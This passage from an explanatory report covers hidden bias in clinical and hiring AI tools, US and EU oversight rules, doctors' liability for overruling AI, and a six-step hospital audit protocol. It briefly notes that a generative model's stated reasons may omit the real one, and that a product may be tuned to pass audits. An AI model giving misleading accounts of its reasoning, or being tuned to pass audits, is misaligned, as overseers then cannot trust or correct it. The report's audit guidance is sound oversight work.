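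Compliance with human oversight requirements is also hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses this problem. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that a hospital runs a training course and that its software has an override button. But to learn whether doctors catch wrong advice, someone has to test them with advice known to be wrong.

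The 2026 amendment removed one obstacle to auditing. European data law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity or health, which a bank or hospital may need in order to compare groups. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends this exception to organisations that use such systems and to providers and users of other AI. They may use the data only when it is strictly necessary and when synthetic or anonymised data would not do. A hospital that wants to audit its model therefore has a firmer legal basis for doing so, but the article states that the extension creates no obligation to look for bias.

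### Rules in the United States

In the United States, much of the software that advises doctors is not legally a medical device, under an exemption Congress created in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced its 2022 guidance on the exemption with a revised version on 6 January 2026.

The software has to meet four criteria. For example, it must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, and it must support a health professional's decision. The fourth criterion matters most for hidden bias. It requires the software to let the professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations" (quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026), so that the professional doesn't rely mainly on it.

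This makes sense for a program that applies a published formula, because a doctor can check the formula. It works badly for a generative model whose stated reasons may leave out the real one, as they did in the loan experiment. A product with a hidden bias could therefore appear to meet the criterion and never undergo the FDA's device review.

The new guidance loosened the rules for software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate", a phrase it does not define. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* gives the example of software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnosis, which the radiologist then revises. That is a sensible use of a language model, but the radiologist is likely to anchor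 on the draft.

The guidance still covers automation bias. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, the FDA moved that discussion to the fourth criterion, where it bears on whether the doctor can review the advice properly. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance never specifically mentions AI and that the agency issued it without asking for public comment.

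The FDA has since begun to consider generative AI separately. On 18 August, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, covering risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports hundreds of comments from patients, health care providers and companies. The discussion paper is a request for views, so it doesn't bind anyone yet.

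According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA's framework would rate a device on how independently it acts and how serious an incorrect output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the idea. The second scale could miss hidden bias, because a model that favours one of two acceptable treatments may produce no incorrect output. Such a model could score as low-risk and still affect thousands of patients. Monitoring after sale might find the pattern if the FDA required companies to report results by patient group.

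Federal civil rights rules address the problem more directly. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act on tools that support decisions about patient care. From May 2025, it required hospitals and others that receive federal health funds to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability, colour or national origin as an input. They also had to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

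That suits an older program with a field for race. A language model reads the whole record, so almost any such tool could use any of these characteristics, and a hospital would learn very little from a list of inputs. A hospital that took "reasonable efforts" to include paired-case tests might find a hidden bias, but the rule doesn't specify those tests. It also mostly wouldn't cover biases that depend on income or on a colleague's sceptical wording in the notes.

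New York City's Local Law 144 goes further by requiring somebody to count. Since July 2023, an employer that relies substantially on an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions has needed an independent audit of it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

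If a tool selects 50% of one group and 54% of another, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.93. The law sets no minimum, but US employers have long used 0.80 as a rough warning level, so this tool would raise no concern. The ratio reflects both bias and real differences between candidates. An audit under this law could reveal a large bias by sex or race. A tool with effects of 3 to 5 percentage points, the size found in the hiring tests, would probably pass, and the audit wouldn't test for preferences based on age, disability or writing style.

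Few employers seem to have published audits. Wright and colleagues (2024) examined 391 employers in *Null Compliance* and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to candidates from 13. Some of the others may have been within the law, because employers largely judge for themselves whether their tools are covered. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. City officials had identified one problem among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

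### When overruling the model is a legal risk

Most of these rules depend on a professional who is willing to overrule the model. Fear of a lawsuit may make doctors less willing to do so.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes two simulated malpractice cases that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues presented to mock jurors. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the first case and 78.7% in the second. They sided with the patient less often when the AI had also missed the problem.

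The jurors' judgment was defensible because the AI was right in both cases, and a correct warning that a doctor ignored is relevant evidence. The experiment doesn't show that juries punish doctors for rejecting bad advice, and such rejections would seldom lead to an injury or a lawsuit. The experiment also concerned AI that reads scans, not a generative model that produces arguments for its conclusions.

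A doctor has to decide whether to follow the model before knowing if its recommendation is right. If she overrules it and is wrong, the record will show that she rejected a warning. If she follows it and it is wrong, she can point out that her decision matched the software's recommendation. This gives an unsure doctor a reason to defer to the model, and doctors are often unsure in exactly the cases where bias in the model would have most of its effect.

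Legal risk would probably reinforce a bias toward too many scans but do little to correct a bias toward too few. If a model recommends too many scans for wealthy patients, a doctor worried about lawsuits will probably order them. Bernstein expects more of this "defensive medicine". If the model recommends too few scans for poor patients, a doctor can order more with little risk of being sued over a scan that finds nothing. But she also has some legal protection if she follows the advice and misses a disease.

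Bernstein's team found that fewer jurors sided with the patient when they had seen how often the AI was wrong, and that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk. A hospital that measures its model's error rate and records what its doctors checked would therefore protect its doctors as well as its patients.

*Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. Its policy would hold hospitals and companies responsible when they require doctors to use a product that then causes harm. AI companies would have to carry liability insurance and disclose performance data.

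Making a hospital responsible for the tools it imposes seems right, since the hospital can audit them and a single doctor can't. Protecting doctors from liability is more doubtful. A law that protected those who followed a faulty model, but not those who overruled a correct one, would give doctors another reason to agree with the model. Protecting any careful, documented judgement, whether or not it matched the model's, would avoid this problem.

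### An audit that a hospital or agency could run

No rule described here requires all the tests that the evidence shows are needed, but a hospital, bank or public agency could run them itself. The following six steps are written for a hospital.

1. Decide which features should not affect the advice. A group that includes clinicians and patients should do this before anyone sees results, or it will be tempted to explain away whatever turns up. Income, housing, a patient's name and dialect are good candidates, along with the tone of earlier notes, since sceptical wording moved treatment advice more than demographic labels did. Age and sex need a decision for each condition, because they are sometimes medically relevant. The group should also set the smallest gap that would matter. To widen the list, the hospital can have a language model propose features from its own files, as the automated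 search for hiring and loan biases did, and treat anything an auditing agent reports as a further lead.

2. Run paired cases built from local records. Staff should leave out any record whose medical meaning would change with the feature. About 390 pairs are enough to detect a gap of 4 percentage points if the answers are fairly stable, or about 660 for each feature when testing ten. The sample should include many borderline cases, because gaps in the dizziness study were larger when the diagnosis was less clear. Each unchanged record also needs a second run, to show how often the advice changes by chance. If the tool writes summaries, staff should also compare what it leaves out of each version, since that was the main fault in the London care summaries.

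3. Test the whole system as doctors use it. A clean result for the underlying model says little about a product that adds the vendor's instructions, a library of guidelines and a colleague's notes. The hospital should send its pairs through the live service with the usual settings. Where the tool chooses between retrieved documents, staff should repeat the test with the documents in the opposite order, which often changed the choice in the guideline experiment. An agent needs a different test. Staff can give it the same analysis 30 times without expressing a preference and list the choices it makes at each step. If it nearly always defines an outcome in the same way, the hospital's own experts should decide whether that is the definition they want.

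4. Measure how well the reviewers catch errors. The hospital can put known faults into practice cases, or into a working queue with a safeguard that stops the false advice before it reaches a patient. Researchers have already added old mammograms to radiologists' normal workload in much the same way. Many of the planted faults should be omissions, given how much of the severe harm in NOHARM came from them. Doctors record a first judgement, see the advice and then decide. To estimate relative self-reliance to within 10 percentage points, the hospital needs about 96 decisions in which the doctor was right at first and the advice was wrong. If doctors are right at first in 70% of the planted cases, that means planting about 137. At one fault in every 50 cases, a realistic rate, it would take nearly 7,000 reviews, so a small hospital will have to use a higher rate and expect its doctors to be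 more alert than usual. To test for slant, it can pick cases with two acceptable options, let a coin flip decide which one the tool favours, and count how often doctors follow it.

5. Pool the overrides and the outcomes. For every real case, the hospital should keep the advice, the final decision and, where possible, the doctor's first judgement. It can then compare how often the advice reversed that judgement in different groups of patients. Suppose it turned a planned referral into no referral for 3% of one group and 2% of another. Detecting that difference would take about 3,800 cases in each group, so hospitals that use the same product should combine their figures. A gap in these records may reflect real medical differences, and the way to find out is to test the feature with paired cases. The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. Doctors who overrule 2% of recommendations may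 have an excellent model or may have stopped reading, and only the planted errors can tell the hospital which. Some outcomes will be missing, so a specialist who hasn't seen the model's advice could review a random sample of the patients for whom it recommended nothing further.

6. Repeat the tests after every update. A new prompt or guideline library can alter the advice as much as a new model. The hospital's contract should therefore require notice of changes and a period in which both versions are available. Running the same pairs through both shows whether a gap has grown, though detecting a change of 4 points takes roughly twice as many pairs as detecting a 4-point gap in one version. A repair calls for a new test too, since it can introduce errors of its own. The hospital should keep some of its cases private and replace a few each time. Otherwise the vendor may end up tuning the product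 to pass the audit.
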